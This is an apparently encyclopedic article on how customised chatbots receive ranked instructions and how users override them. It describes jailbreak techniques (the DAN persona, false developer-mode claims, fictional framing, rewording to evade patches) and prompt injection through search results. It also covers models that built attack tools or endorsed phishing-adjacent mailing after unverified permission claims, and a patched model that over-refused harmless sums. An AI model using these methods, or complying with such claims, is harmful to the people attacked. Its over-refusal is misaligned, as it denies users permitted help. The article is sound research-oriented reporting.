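# Customised chatbots and the overriding of their system instructions

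## How a chatbot receives its instructions and who may change them

A customised chatbot is a general chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that someone has set up for a narrower purpose, for example answering a shop's customers, teaching beginners' German, playing a character or drafting fraudulent emails. Whoever sets it up is the builder, and whoever then talks to it is a user. Few builders train a language model themselves. They take one from a provider, the company that trained it and gave it its built-in instructions, and add written instructions, reference files, connections to other software or sometimes further training.

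Most of what builders add is ordinary prose. It usually goes into the system prompt, a text that comes before the conversation, sets out how the model should behave and is normally hidden from the user. Because the instructions are ordinary prose, anyone who can write can customise a chatbot, and users can try to override its instructions by writing their own. Whether they succeed depends a good deal on how the instructions reach the model, which is very different from how other software receives commands.

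### One text with several authors

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a continuation. The software around the model builds that sequence from separate messages and marks each with a role. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, lists five roles (OpenAI, 2025): system for messages from OpenAI, developer for those from the chatbot's builder, user for those from the end user, assistant for the model's replies, and tool for the output of programs such as a web search. Because the application assigns these roles, a user who types "this is a system message" into the chat box has still sent a user message.

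OpenAI uses the term "developer message" for what most builders call their system prompt. System messages and developer messages are both system prompts in the ordinary sense, and the difference matters only when they conflict.

An operating system checks an employee's rights before it carries out a command, so an employee without administrator rights cannot delete system files. A language model has no such check. The same network processes the provider's rules, the builder's instructions, the user's question and the text of any web page retrieved by a search, and all of them affect the reply through the same calculations. The system message carries more weight than the user's only if training has taught the model to treat text with that label differently. Such training makes the right behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it.

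Tools can bring text written by strangers into the same sequence as the builder's and user's words. When a chatbot needs to look something up, the model writes a message to the search tool, the software runs the search and appends the result to the sequence, and the model then runs again on the longer text. That result can include text from a page that neither the builder nor the user has read.

No one involved necessarily sees the whole sequence. OpenAI may insert system messages that the builder does not know about. Users typically see only their own messages and the replies, and the model cannot tell whether the builder and the user are different people. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026), a review of research and policy on system prompts, calls this arrangement a "prompt stack", in which several parties' instructions shape one output although the parties cannot fully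 see each other's constraints.

### From a tone setting to new weights

Users make the mildest customisations themselves. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, ChatGPT's personalisation menu lets them pick a base style and tone and adjust traits such as warmth and the use of emoji. These choices change how the chatbot talks but do not lift restrictions set by anyone else.

A builder's system prompt can give a chatbot a name, a job, a list of forbidden subjects and a set of tools. The best-known example of a chatbot customised this way is a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a builder makes from instructions, files and tools without retraining. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) collected 1,309 system prompts for *Who Controls the Conversation?*, of which 1,107 were for single-purpose chatbots of this sort. These 1,107 prompts averaged about 2,800 characters, roughly a page, compared with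 nearly 12,000 for the nine that Anthropic had published for Claude. More than 40% of the text segments in the single-purpose prompts dealt with who the chatbot was meant to be, compared with a little over 25% in prompts for general-purpose products.

Sources disagree about how much authority such a prompt has. Neumann and colleagues treat the makers of custom GPTs as "novice developers" whose instructions rank lowest. OpenAI, however, gives custom GPTs as an example of third parties acting as developers inside ChatGPT, and developers outrank users. On OpenAI's reading, a user who persuades a custom GPT to abandon its builder's rules has overridden a higher-ranking instruction. If builder and user held the same rank, the user's later message would replace the builder's earlier one. OpenAI's reading is the one to use because OpenAI wrote the ranking and trains its models on it.

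A builder can fine-tune a model by training it further on examples of the desired behaviour. This adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service and keep the weights on their own machines. In the review by Neumann and colleagues, some studies found a system prompt faster and cheaper, with strong results, while others found that fine-tuning worked better. Unlike a system prompt, fine-tuning can also weaken the provider's built-in instructions, which are partly stored in the same weights.

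A builder who holds a model's weights has the most control. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The *Model Release Notes* list two from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025 for teams that want to run and customise models on their own infrastructure. Someone with the weights can write every message, including the system message, and can train away any restraints the provider built in. The provider can publish terms of use, but it no longer has direct control over how the builder uses the model.

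### Defaults and fixed rules

Much customisation is therefore what providers intend. In a March 2026 explanation of its approach, OpenAI separates a small set of hard rules, which neither users nor builders can override, from a larger set of defaults. In its examples, the safety rule should prevail when a user asks for help making a bomb, but a user's request to be roasted should generally prevail over the lower-ranking policy against abuse.

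OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority, whether it comes from the Model Spec or from a message. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec has the following levels.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Who may set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec | Nobody, not even OpenAI through a system message |
| System | The Model Spec or OpenAI's system messages | OpenAI |
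| Developer | The builder, plus some defaults in the Model Spec | OpenAI; builders may change the defaults |
| User | The user, plus some defaults in the Model Spec | OpenAI and the builder; users may change the defaults |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec, many of them on style | Builders and users, even by implication |
| No authority | Tool output, quoted text, the model's earlier replies | Such text counts as information, unless a higher level grants it authority |

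Guideline-level instructions are the easiest to override because a user can do so implicitly. For example, asking the chatbot to talk like a realistic pirate switches off the guideline against swearing. Overriding a user-level default requires an explicit instruction. In ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI commits to not letting customisation or personalisation override anything above the guideline level. It encourages companies that build on its models to do the same but does not require it.

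If two messages at the same level conflict, the later one takes precedence. A user who asks for a long answer and then a short one, for example, has changed their mind without breaking any rule.

The current Model Spec appeared on 29 October 2026 alongside OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It groups the guidance under five values but keeps the earlier division of responsibilities. According to Newsroom America's summary of the company's account, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, builders direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", with the Model Spec still the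 only source of root-level rules.

The rules that count as fixed can change. Until September 2025, rules in OpenAI's Model Spec and rules in system messages had equal authority; OpenAI then ranked the Model Spec's rules higher. A year later, Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI had demoted one principle, that the model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions, from root level to user level. Anyone testing whether a chatbot "broke its rules" therefore has to state which rules were in force on the day of the test and who was entitled to change them.

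Anthropic addresses the same questions in a constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. It names three "principals" whose wishes Claude should serve: Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the end users. Operators may adjust Claude's default behaviour, restrict it, or widen what users can ask for, all within Anthropic's policies. Claude should help users within the limits the operator has set. Anthropic can also issue more specific guidelines, on medical advice or jailbreaks for instance, which rank above general helpfulness but should never conflict with the constitution as a whole. A few hard constraints rank above everything else and cover things Claude should never do, whoever asks.

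Anthropic's order is much the same as OpenAI's, but OpenAI mostly writes rules of action, while Anthropic relies more on explanation and judgement. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* credits Anthropic with providing concrete tools for interpreting Claude's decisions and with openly stating that its own interests take precedence over those of operators and users, even though many passages offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules. Anthropic writes that it wants Claude to understand the hard constraints and ideally to agree with them. A columnist in ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* took this for an invitation to debate and doubted that the document would make Claude's output safe or even predictable. The worry is fair, because users attack the system by arguing with it,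 but only tests can settle it. Clear rules don't prove that a model will obey them, either. In the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI still concedes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out.

### The priority rule, worked through

The order of priority among provider, builder, user and tool is called the instruction hierarchy. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) wrote it as a formal rule so that they could train a model to follow it. The rule ranks the roles, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user and tool.

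Let B₀ be the set of all responses the model could possibly give. Each role's instructions pick out a set of responses that would satisfy them; call the set for the i-th role Cᵢ. Going down the ranking, the rule updates the set of acceptable responses at each step:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if that intersection contains at least one response;

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if it contains none.

The symbol ∩ means the overlap of two sets. The formula starts with all the options and applies each role's requirements in turn to narrow them, ignoring any role whose requirements would leave no options.

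Suppose the provider's system message for a cooking chatbot forbids dangerous instructions and asks for nothing else, so B₁ contains every harmless response. The builder tells the bot to answer only in French and only about cooking. Many harmless responses do both, and B₂ contains only those. A user then asks for a short soup recipe. Some responses in B₂ fit this request, so the overlap is not empty. B₃ contains the harmless, short soup recipes written in French, and the bot picks one of them.

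Next the user asks for tax advice in English. C₃ is the set of responses that give tax advice in English. None of them is a French text about cooking, so C₃ and B₂ do not overlap. Under the rule, the request has no effect, and B₃ equals B₂. The bot may still produce any harmless French text about cooking.

The sensible reply is a sentence in French explaining that the bot only discusses cooking, which arguably falls within the builder's instructions. But an unrequested recipe for leek soup satisfies the rule just as well. The rule determines which responses are acceptable but not which of them is good, so the model's other training has to determine that.

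A request that only partly conflicts with the builder's instructions causes more trouble, because the formula, read literally, discards the whole message if any part of it is incompatible. Suppose the user asks for a soup recipe in English. Only the language conflicts with the builder's instructions, so a helpful bot would give the recipe in French. But C₃ is the set of English soup recipes, which has no overlap with B₂, so the formula discards the request for soup as well.

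Guo and colleagues probably do not mean this. They say that the model ignores the conflicting lower-priority *instructions*, which suggests that it filters instructions individually rather than as one set per role. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model likewise collects all the candidate instructions, removes those that conflict with something of higher priority, and follows the rest. In the soup example, it would keep the request for a recipe and drop the request for English. This reading has its own difficulties, because someone must decide where one instruction ends and the next begins, and two requests that each fit the builder's rules separately may not fit them together.

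The same procedure covers permitted changes, provided that defaults are applied in order of rank. The guideline against swearing comes from OpenAI but ranks below the user, so the chatbot applies it after the user's pirate request. That request has already narrowed the possible responses to salty pirate talk, and the guideline would rule out all of them, so the chatbot drops it. Accounts of chatbots "ignoring their instructions" often confuse who wrote a rule with how it ranks.

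### Override, jailbreak, injection, disclosure

An override occurs when a chatbot follows an instruction from a lower-priority source over a conflicting one from a higher-priority source. If the cooking bot gives tax advice at a user's request, the user has overridden the builder only if the builder had restricted the bot to cooking.

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model break its safety rules. Persuading a cooking bot to give tax advice is not a jailbreak, because nobody's safety is at stake. Jailbreaks also do not require a builder who has customised the chatbot, since people try them on plain ChatGPT.

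Prompt injection describes a route. Someone hides instructions in content that the model will read, such as a web page, a file or a tool result, and the model obeys them. The user is often the victim. Neumann and colleagues reproduce an example in which a chatbot looks up a basketball score and one of the search results contains an order to email the user's conversation history to an attacker. (Usage varies: Guo and colleagues speak of "direct and indirect" prompt injection, and others likewise apply the word to things a user types openly. The narrower sense keeps it apart from the jailbreak.)

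Prompt disclosure occurs when a chatbot reveals instructions or files that its builder meant to keep hidden. It counts as an override only if the builder or provider told the model to keep them secret, because otherwise the model has broken no instruction.

The formal rule handles the basketball case if the system message forbids sending private data to outsiders. It works less well against an injection that conflicts with no higher-ranking instruction. Suppose the cooking bot searches for recipes and one page contains a hidden line telling chatbots to recommend a certain brand of stock cube. The line is compatible with every higher-ranking message, since a French soup recipe can mention a brand. Tool messages have the lowest rank in the order of Guo and colleagues, but they do have a rank, so the formula, read literally, lets the line narrow the set, and the bot recommends the stock cube.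 OpenAI's Model Spec addresses this by giving tool output no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates some. Since October 2025, however, according to the *Model Release Notes*, a model may in some cases treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority, when this matches what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects.

### Who should hold the control

Providers chose this order of priority. People disagree about whether that choice should be theirs, and whether users should at least be able to see the instructions that rank above their own.

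OpenAI defends ranking builders above users by appealing to competition. It gives builders broad latitude and trusts that those who restrict their users too tightly will do worse in an open market. But users can hardly compare restrictions they cannot read. Most providers keep their system prompts confidential, and many instruct their models to refuse requests for them. They have good reasons to do so, since confidentiality protects proprietary work and keeps details of the safeguards from attackers.

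Neumann and colleagues showed 109 users examples of real system prompts from Anthropic and xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, and asked what they thought. Only 12% had been fully unaware that such instructions existed, while 43% had known and 45% had suspected it. Nearly all saw benefits, mainly safety and accuracy, and 84% also saw risks. Their main concern was that system prompts might build a biased view of the world into the answers.

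About 89% of respondents wanted some transparency, although 73% agreed that publishing system prompts carries security risks and 57% that it invites misuse. About 27% wanted the full text and 23% preferred a summary. Most (79%) wanted some influence over the instructions, but only 8% wanted to edit them without restriction. The most popular options were setting preferences (20%), choosing among presets (15%) and having the system adapt automatically (14%).

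The group was small and fairly confident of its knowledge of AI, and 44% of its members used AI at least daily, so the percentages should not be taken to represent the general public. Respondents can also ask for transparency in a survey without giving anything up. Still, the gap between 79% and 8% is wide enough to be meaningful. Most of these users asked for something similar to the range that the Model Spec already leaves open as defaults, but they cannot see what falls outside it.

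Governments have begun to ask for system prompts too. In the United States, Executive Order 14319 of July 2025 allows firms that sell language models to federal agencies to disclose a system prompt as evidence that the model is ideologically neutral. Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, from the same month, providers of the most advanced models include the system prompt in a specification for evaluators. Both measures assume that a model's instructions show how it is meant to behave and that it will behave that way. But when Neumann and colleagues reviewed the claims about system prompts in 287 papers, they found the literature split on nearly every point, including whether prompts keep behaviour stable and whether they improve or weaken security. Some of the papers reported models that followed lower-priority instructions more reliably than higher-priority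 ones. The review concludes that a regulator who inspects only the text risks a "false sense of control".

The review counts claims and does not rerun experiments, and its search ended with 2025, so part of the disagreement may come from older and weaker models. How reliably current models comply has to be measured. The review's practical complaint holds regardless of the model. The European code does not require providers to number the versions of a system prompt or log changes, and prompts change quickly. On 9 July 2025 xAI deleted a line from Grok's system prompt that had encouraged well-substantiated but politically incorrect claims. It added a similar line on 12 July and revised the prompt again on 15 July, so an evaluator with a single copy from that week would have had the wrong text within days. Outsiders know about these edits because xAI keeps the prompt in a public repository that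 records each change.

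## Jailbreak prompts shared on public websites

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, users were sharing jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's rules, on Reddit. Within months, they had websites for storing and rating them.

### DAN and the first catalogues

The best-known early jailbreak was DAN, short for "do anything now". In December 2022, a 22-year-old student who gave his name only as Walker posted a prompt on Reddit that told ChatGPT to play a character called DAN that had no rules. In that role, according to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), ChatGPT said the CIA killed President Kennedy and gave its thoughts on Hitler. Walker told Business Insider that he wanted a neutral version of the chatbot because the restrictions also seemed to block harmless material, while other users were deliberately making "evil" versions.

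Within days some users found that the prompt had stopped working. They suspected a patch, though OpenAI declined to comment. They changed the wording until it worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. By February 2023, asking ChatGPT to pretend was no longer enough, and a user called SessionGloomy published DAN 5.0, which added a points game and an empty threat that the character would cease to exist. Many users reported success, but the prompt never worked reliably. SessionGloomy wrote, in a post quoted by Futurism, that ChatGPT "snaps awake" and refuses if a request is too obvious.

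Early in 2023 Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, opened a website called Jailbreak Chat. According to NDTV's *22-Year-Old's 'Jailbreak' Prompts "Unlock Next Level" In ChatGPT*, he filled it with prompts from Reddit and other forums and some of his own. The Spanish blogger Alvy (2023), in *Una recopilación de jailbreaks para ChatGPT con triquiñuelas de todo tipo*, found dozens of prompts there in April. Visitors could vote on them and sort them by age, votes or a "JB score", whose meaning Alvy had to guess. The site stopped updating after May 2023, but by then others were collecting jailbreak prompts too. FlowGPT let users publish prompts of all kinds under tags, including "jailbreak", and several servers on the chat platform Discord had channels for collecting jailbreak prompts.

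### 1,405 prompts from fourteen sources

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. Of these, 1,405 (9.3%) were jailbreaks. The websites supplied 509 of them, Discord 469, Reddit 425 and the datasets two.

The researchers mostly relied on users' own labels to decide what counted as a jailbreak. For example, they counted posts tagged "Jailbreak" and everything on sites devoted to the subject. As a check, three people independently labelled 400 of the prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

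Most contributors were amateurs, and 79% of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks shared only one. Another 28 accounts continued sharing them for more than 100 days, and the most prolific refined and posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days. From September 2023, websites supplied more than three-quarters of new jailbreaks. Some users had begun to offer a prompt and a model together as a service. Paid criminal services and custom GPTs advertised as jailbreaks also combined the two.

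Many of the prompts were copies or revisions of one another, so Shen and colleagues sorted them into groups. They compared every pair by Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, and linked the pairs that were similar enough. A standard algorithm for finding clusters in networks then produced 131 groups, 91% of which held fewer than nine prompts. These small groups involved an average of two accounts and lasted an average of 42 days, compared with 24 accounts and 208 days for the 11 larger groups.

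DAN and its close variants formed one of the large groups. The collection includes prompts from this group dated 8 January to 11 October 2023, though Walker's post appeared a few weeks earlier. The researchers think the prompts may have stopped circulating because providers kept releasing patches. A second group combined the persona with false claims, such as that ChatGPT was running in a special mode for developers. Other prompts placed the forbidden question inside a fictional world, or asked for two characters, one of whom always contradicted the other. The prompts averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts, but longer ones did not work significantly better.

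### How well they worked

To measure how well the prompts worked, the researchers took 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy then restricted, from malware to legal advice, and had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each. They picked five prompts from each of the 11 large groups and asked the model every question five times with each prompt, for a total of 107,250 test cases. An attempt succeeded if the reply answered the question and failed if it refused or only described the topic. For comparison, they also asked the questions without a jailbreak prompt.

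| Model | Success without a jailbreak | Average of 55 jailbreaks | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT) | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

The averages combine very different results for different subjects. Without a jailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the questions on political lobbying but fewer than 1% of those on fraud. Political lobbying had the highest success rate under attack across the six models, so Shen and colleagues called it the most vulnerable subject. But the models rarely refused those questions even without a jailbreak, and on GPT-3.5 the jailbreaks lowered the rate to 90%. The fraud questions give a better idea of the prompts' effect. The average jailbreak raised the success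 rate on them from 0.7% to 63%, and the best one reached 100%.

Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days. Some of the most effective prompts came from the group that combined a persona with false claims and from a group that asked for profanity in every sentence. However, popularity was a poor predictor of success. The researchers tested 129 prompts from the small groups on GPT-3.5, and these succeeded 64% of the time on average, only slightly less often than the well-known prompts. Sixteen of them succeeded more than 95% of the time.

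### Why a persona can compete with a safety rule

DAN exploited a model's ability to stay in character, which builders of customised chatbots depend on. A language school or a games company, for example, would have little use for a model without it. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreaks were similar in meaning to the ordinary prompts that people write for games and stories, which makes it hard to filter out jailbreaks without also blocking ordinary prompts.

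Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told The Washington Post that the empty threat in DAN 5.0 worked because the model picks likely next words, and a plausible reply to a death threat is to act afraid and comply. The same reasoning applies to the whole persona. Several hundred words about a character who never refuses make a refusal unlikely, but safety training makes one likely whenever the question is dangerous. The model follows the stronger tendency, which would explain why a blatantly dangerous request could make it drop the persona.

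One odd result suggests that the persona in a jailbreak prompt steers the model's replies. GPT-3.5 readily drafted campaign emails for different groups of voters. But when Shen and colleagues combined the same request with a jailbreak that cast the model in a sexual role, it declined on the grounds that such work was not the character's purpose. This evidence is indirect, since they studied the models' replies and not their internal workings.

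The instruction hierarchy allows a user to ask for a persona. A rebellious character can be played with harmless replies, so the model should play it but still refuse to write a fraud manual. A persona jailbreak succeeds when the model treats the forbidden answer as part of playing the character.

### Patches and small variations

OpenAI eventually blocked most of the catalogued prompts. Shen and colleagues repeated their test on three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023. The average success rate was 68.5% for the March version, 67.1% for June's and 10.3% for November's. Success without a jailbreak stayed at about 41% throughout, so the model had not become stricter about the questions themselves and seemed instead to be recognising the jailbreak prompts. The November version even refused sums such as 1 + 1 when the researchers attached a blocked jailbreak to them. This is an example of over-refusal,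 in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a forbidden one.

Rewording the prompts easily evaded this kind of recognition. The most successful of the major prompts worked 47.7% of the time on the November version. Changing 5% of its words raised the rate to 77.8%, and changing 10% raised it to 85.7%. On average, the researchers needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat a prompt's original score. Three prompts from the small groups still worked after the patch without any changes, with success rates above 80%.

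GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and most of the early catalogues of jailbreak prompts are out of date. In December 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum with about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it and over 229,000 by the time of the ban, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). But developers have continued to patch jailbreaks on much newer systems, and users have continued to vary the prompts in response.

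In early May 2026, Mindgard, a British company that tests AI products for weaknesses, examined a harmless prompt that had gone viral because it made ChatGPT produce strange pictures. After a word or two was changed, the prompt produced graphic images of sexual abuse and torture that the testers had not specifically requested. Mindgard reported the flaw that month and went public on 22 June, apparently after receiving no reply. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI then told the BBC it uses multiple safeguards. OpenAI's documentation describes classifiers that screen the request before an image is generated and a reasoning model that inspects the result. The prompt had passed both checks.

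When Mindgard tested again, a minor variation of the prompt still worked. In *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, published on 14 July, Mindgard infers that OpenAI had added "a pretty simple classifier" without changing the model's underlying tendency. Mindgard sells such testing and is guessing from outside, but its inference fits an earlier case. On 1 January it had found a way to get sexualised images of real people from ChatGPT, which it reported on 28 January, according to its *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had fixed the problem, but Mindgard altered the prompt slightly and again got images that should have been blocked.

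The later prompt also worked on Grok, although the journalists who tried it there got only refusals. In Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), Mindgard responded that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. These observations can both be true because a model's output varies from one run to the next. If a prompt works with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A prompt that works one time in ten will probably fail for someone who tries it three times, but it has an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 tries, so a few refusals are weak evidence that a patch has held.

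### Plain claims of permission

Public catalogues contain only the prompts that people chose to share. In August 2026 Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, published an analysis of what attackers typed into coding agents and chatbots such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Its researchers had collected prompt logs from machines running these tools. A Talos researcher told Axios that the attackers had exposed the files online by mistake (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026).

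In the logs Talos examined, attackers usually claimed to be allowed to do the work, and the model complied. Some said they owned the equipment under attack. Others described the job as a hacking competition or a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. Some attackers also split a task into innocent-looking pieces or described it in neutral words, but Talos found no sophisticated encoding or trickery.

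In two cases, a user's unverified claim strongly influenced the model's judgement. One man asked for a tool to flood websites with traffic, supposedly to test the defences of his home network, and the model built it. It began to object when the conversation turned to large numbers of Android televisions, nearly 2,000 of which he already seemed to control, but by then he had the basic tool. Another user, a bulk mailer, wanted to send "account update" messages to people who had never signed up. The model first called the plan "phishing-adjacent". After the mailer said the addresses belonged to former users of his own site, the model reversed its judgement and offered an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies.

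Talos does not report how many requests the models refused, so there is no success rate to compare with those of Shen and colleagues. The sample also includes only attackers who left their logs exposed, and more careful ones may use other methods. Still, the logs record real use, and they show that at least some criminals in 2026 got what they wanted without using anything like DAN.

### What a catalogue can defend against

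A provider can use a list of known jailbreaks to block the listed prompts, train a filter on them, or test each new model to check that earlier fixes still work. The behaviour of the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 suggests that blocking alone stops most people who paste a copied prompt unchanged. These people may well be a large share of casual users, since most contributors to the catalogues posted once and never returned.

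People who reword a jailbreak are harder to stop than those who copy it, and a catalogue of known prompts is always out of date. On average, jailbreaks reached the public websites 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. One family of jailbreaks took 109 days to get there from Discord, apparently because its creators asked one another not to share it where providers might notice. Filters that classify content can in principle catch new wording, but the three that Shen and colleagues tested had little effect. The best, OpenAI's moderation tool, cut the average success rate by nine percentage points.

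The prompts in the Talos logs are difficult to filter for a different reason. A catalogue could list the sentence "I own this server", but honest security testers write it every day, and a filter that blocked it would mostly block them. Whether the claim is true depends on facts outside the conversation, so comparing it with other texts cannot expose a lie. Nick Biasini of Talos acknowledged to Axios that models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living.

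Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely* (2026) concludes that software outside the model should check permission before the model can use a risky tool. It points to one model in the logs that asked for the web address of the bug bounty programme or a written description of the job. Such a request helps only if someone verifies the answer, since an attacker can invent a document as easily as a claim. Convective's advice suits a company that runs its own chatbot and controls the tools behind it. But the attackers in the logs were running agents on their own machines, where only the provider could have demanded proof.

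## The GPT Store and its misused chatbots

A jailbreak prompt on a public website helps only someone who copies it into a chat. From November 2023, a builder could put the same text in a custom GPT's hidden instructions, and anyone who opened that GPT got the jailbreak without seeing it. The builder is then the one breaking OpenAI's rules, and the user may not know.

### How builders made and published custom GPTs

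OpenAI introduced custom GPTs on 6 November 2023 and opened the GPT Store, a public catalogue of them, on 10 January 2024. Making a GPT required no programming. According to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, the builder can either explain in a chat what the GPT should do and let ChatGPT draft it, or fill in a form directly.

Everyone can see the GPT's name, short description and conversation starters, which are sample questions the user can click. The instructions, which apply to every conversation, normally stay hidden. The builder can also upload up to 20 reference files of at most 512 MB each and switch on tools such as web search or image generation. An "action" connects the GPT to an external API, an interface through which one program requests data or services from another. Actions take more technical skill to set up than the rest of the form, and few builders used them.

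Builders give up some control for this convenience. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, builders cannot read users' conversations, and when OpenAI retires a model, it moves the GPTs that used it to a similar one. A builder's instructions can therefore run on a model the builder never tried them on.

At first any paying ChatGPT subscriber could publish in the store. OpenAI checked GPTs with automated systems and human reviewers, and it asked users to report anything that broke the rules. Banned uses included illegal activity, academic dishonesty and attempts to defeat OpenAI's safeguards. Builders could also link to their social media accounts and one website after proving they owned them, but this did not show that the website was safe.

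### What the front page left out

The store's front page showed only about 200 featured or trending GPTs. Users reached the rest through a search box or a direct link. Outside directories such as GPTs Hunter and GPTStore.AI listed many more, and a downloadable dataset called BeeTrove contained similar records.

*GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that such directories mainly copied their entries from the official store and sent visitors back to it. A directory could make an obscure GPT easier to find, but its entries could be incomplete or out of date, so it was a poor guide to which GPTs were still online.

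The size of the store was uncertain. OpenAI said at the January launch that users had created more than 3 million GPTs. A few weeks later, the company Originality.ai estimated that about 159,000 were active in the store (quoted in Januschewsky, 2026, *Custom GPTs werden abgeschaltet*). In late March, the first search by Shen and colleagues found 511,479. OpenAI counted every GPT that users had created, while the other two counted those they could find in public, each using a different method.

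### Early reports of rule-breaking

GPTs that broke the store's policies began to appear within two days of its launch. In March 2024 the news site TechCrunch surveyed the store and found many more, including some that promised to jailbreak ChatGPT. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary of the survey, *GPT Store Shows Lax Moderation* (2024), a few of these got around ChatGPT's safeguards but had stopped working by the time the summary was published.

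Other GPTs posed as Elon Musk or Donald Trump without stating that they were unaffiliated with the real person, or offered conversations with trademarked characters without any sign of permission. Humanizer Pro, which claimed to rewrite AI-generated text to evade detection software, ranked second in the store's Writing category. Its popularity suggests that OpenAI's problem was not limited to obscure entries that reviewers had overlooked. But journalists look for striking examples, and the survey could not show how common such GPTs were.

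### Other stores of user-made chatbots

Several other companies ran similar stores. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, collected 786,036 chatbots from six stores over five months. Most came from the GPT Store, through an existing dataset called GPTZoo.

| Store | Chatbots collected | Instructions obtained | Usage guidelines for builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | 663,119 | 3.5% | Yes |
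| Coze | 51,918 | 2.9% | None |
| FlowGPT | 34,345 | 72.7% | Basic |
| Poe | 16,544 | 36.7% | Yes |
| Cici | 13,060 | 0% | None |
| Character.AI | 7,050 | 25.8% | Basic |

FlowGPT, the site where users had shared jailbreak prompts, also hosted finished chatbots and had about 4 million monthly users. Its builders chose whether to publish their chatbots' instructions, and nearly three-quarters did, so anyone could check those chatbots for jailbreaks. The GPT Store did not show instructions to outsiders, so Hou and colleagues had to extract them from the GPTs. The work was slow and yielded 22,961 sets of instructions. Cici and Character.AI specialised in virtual characters, and Cici required builders to supply only a name and a description.

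Hou and colleagues found that 15,996 of the chatbots, about 2%, produced harmful content such as hate speech or extremism. They judged that 616 could help with malicious work such as writing malware or phishing messages, and that 15,146 had misleading descriptions. To find harmful content, they started from a broad dictionary of 31,783 "toxic" words in eight languages, with categories that included profanity, gambling and politics.

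These totals cannot be used to rank the stores. The researchers collected chatbots from Character.AI, for example, by searching for 232 keywords drawn from the categories of their toxic dictionary, so the 7,050 results probably include an unusually large share of offending chatbots. The study does suggest that stores rarely removed chatbots for policy violations. Of the 5,462 chatbots that disappeared during the five months, Hou and colleagues thought only 132 were likely to have been removed for this reason.

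### A count of misused GPTs

Shen and colleagues built a program, GPTracker, to search the GPT Store repeatedly. The program entered the 10,000 most common English words into the store's search box and saved the public details of every GPT that came up. If a GPT from an earlier round did not appear, the program visited its page to see whether it still existed. After 16 rounds between 26 March and 23 October 2024, the collection held 755,297 GPTs.

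The researchers called a GPT misused if its name, description or conversation starters openly broke OpenAI's policies. They sorted those policies into 11 categories but left out legal, financial and medical advice, because OpenAI's rules on these had become unclear.

To sort the GPTs, the researchers gave each one's public text and the list of policies to a language model, GPT-4o mini. The model assigned a risk score from 0 to 1 for each category, and the researchers averaged three runs. Simple text matching could not do the sorting, because a GPT that detects fake news written by AI has a description much like that of a GPT that writes it. The researchers also tried two programs that compare texts by meaning, and both did no better than chance.

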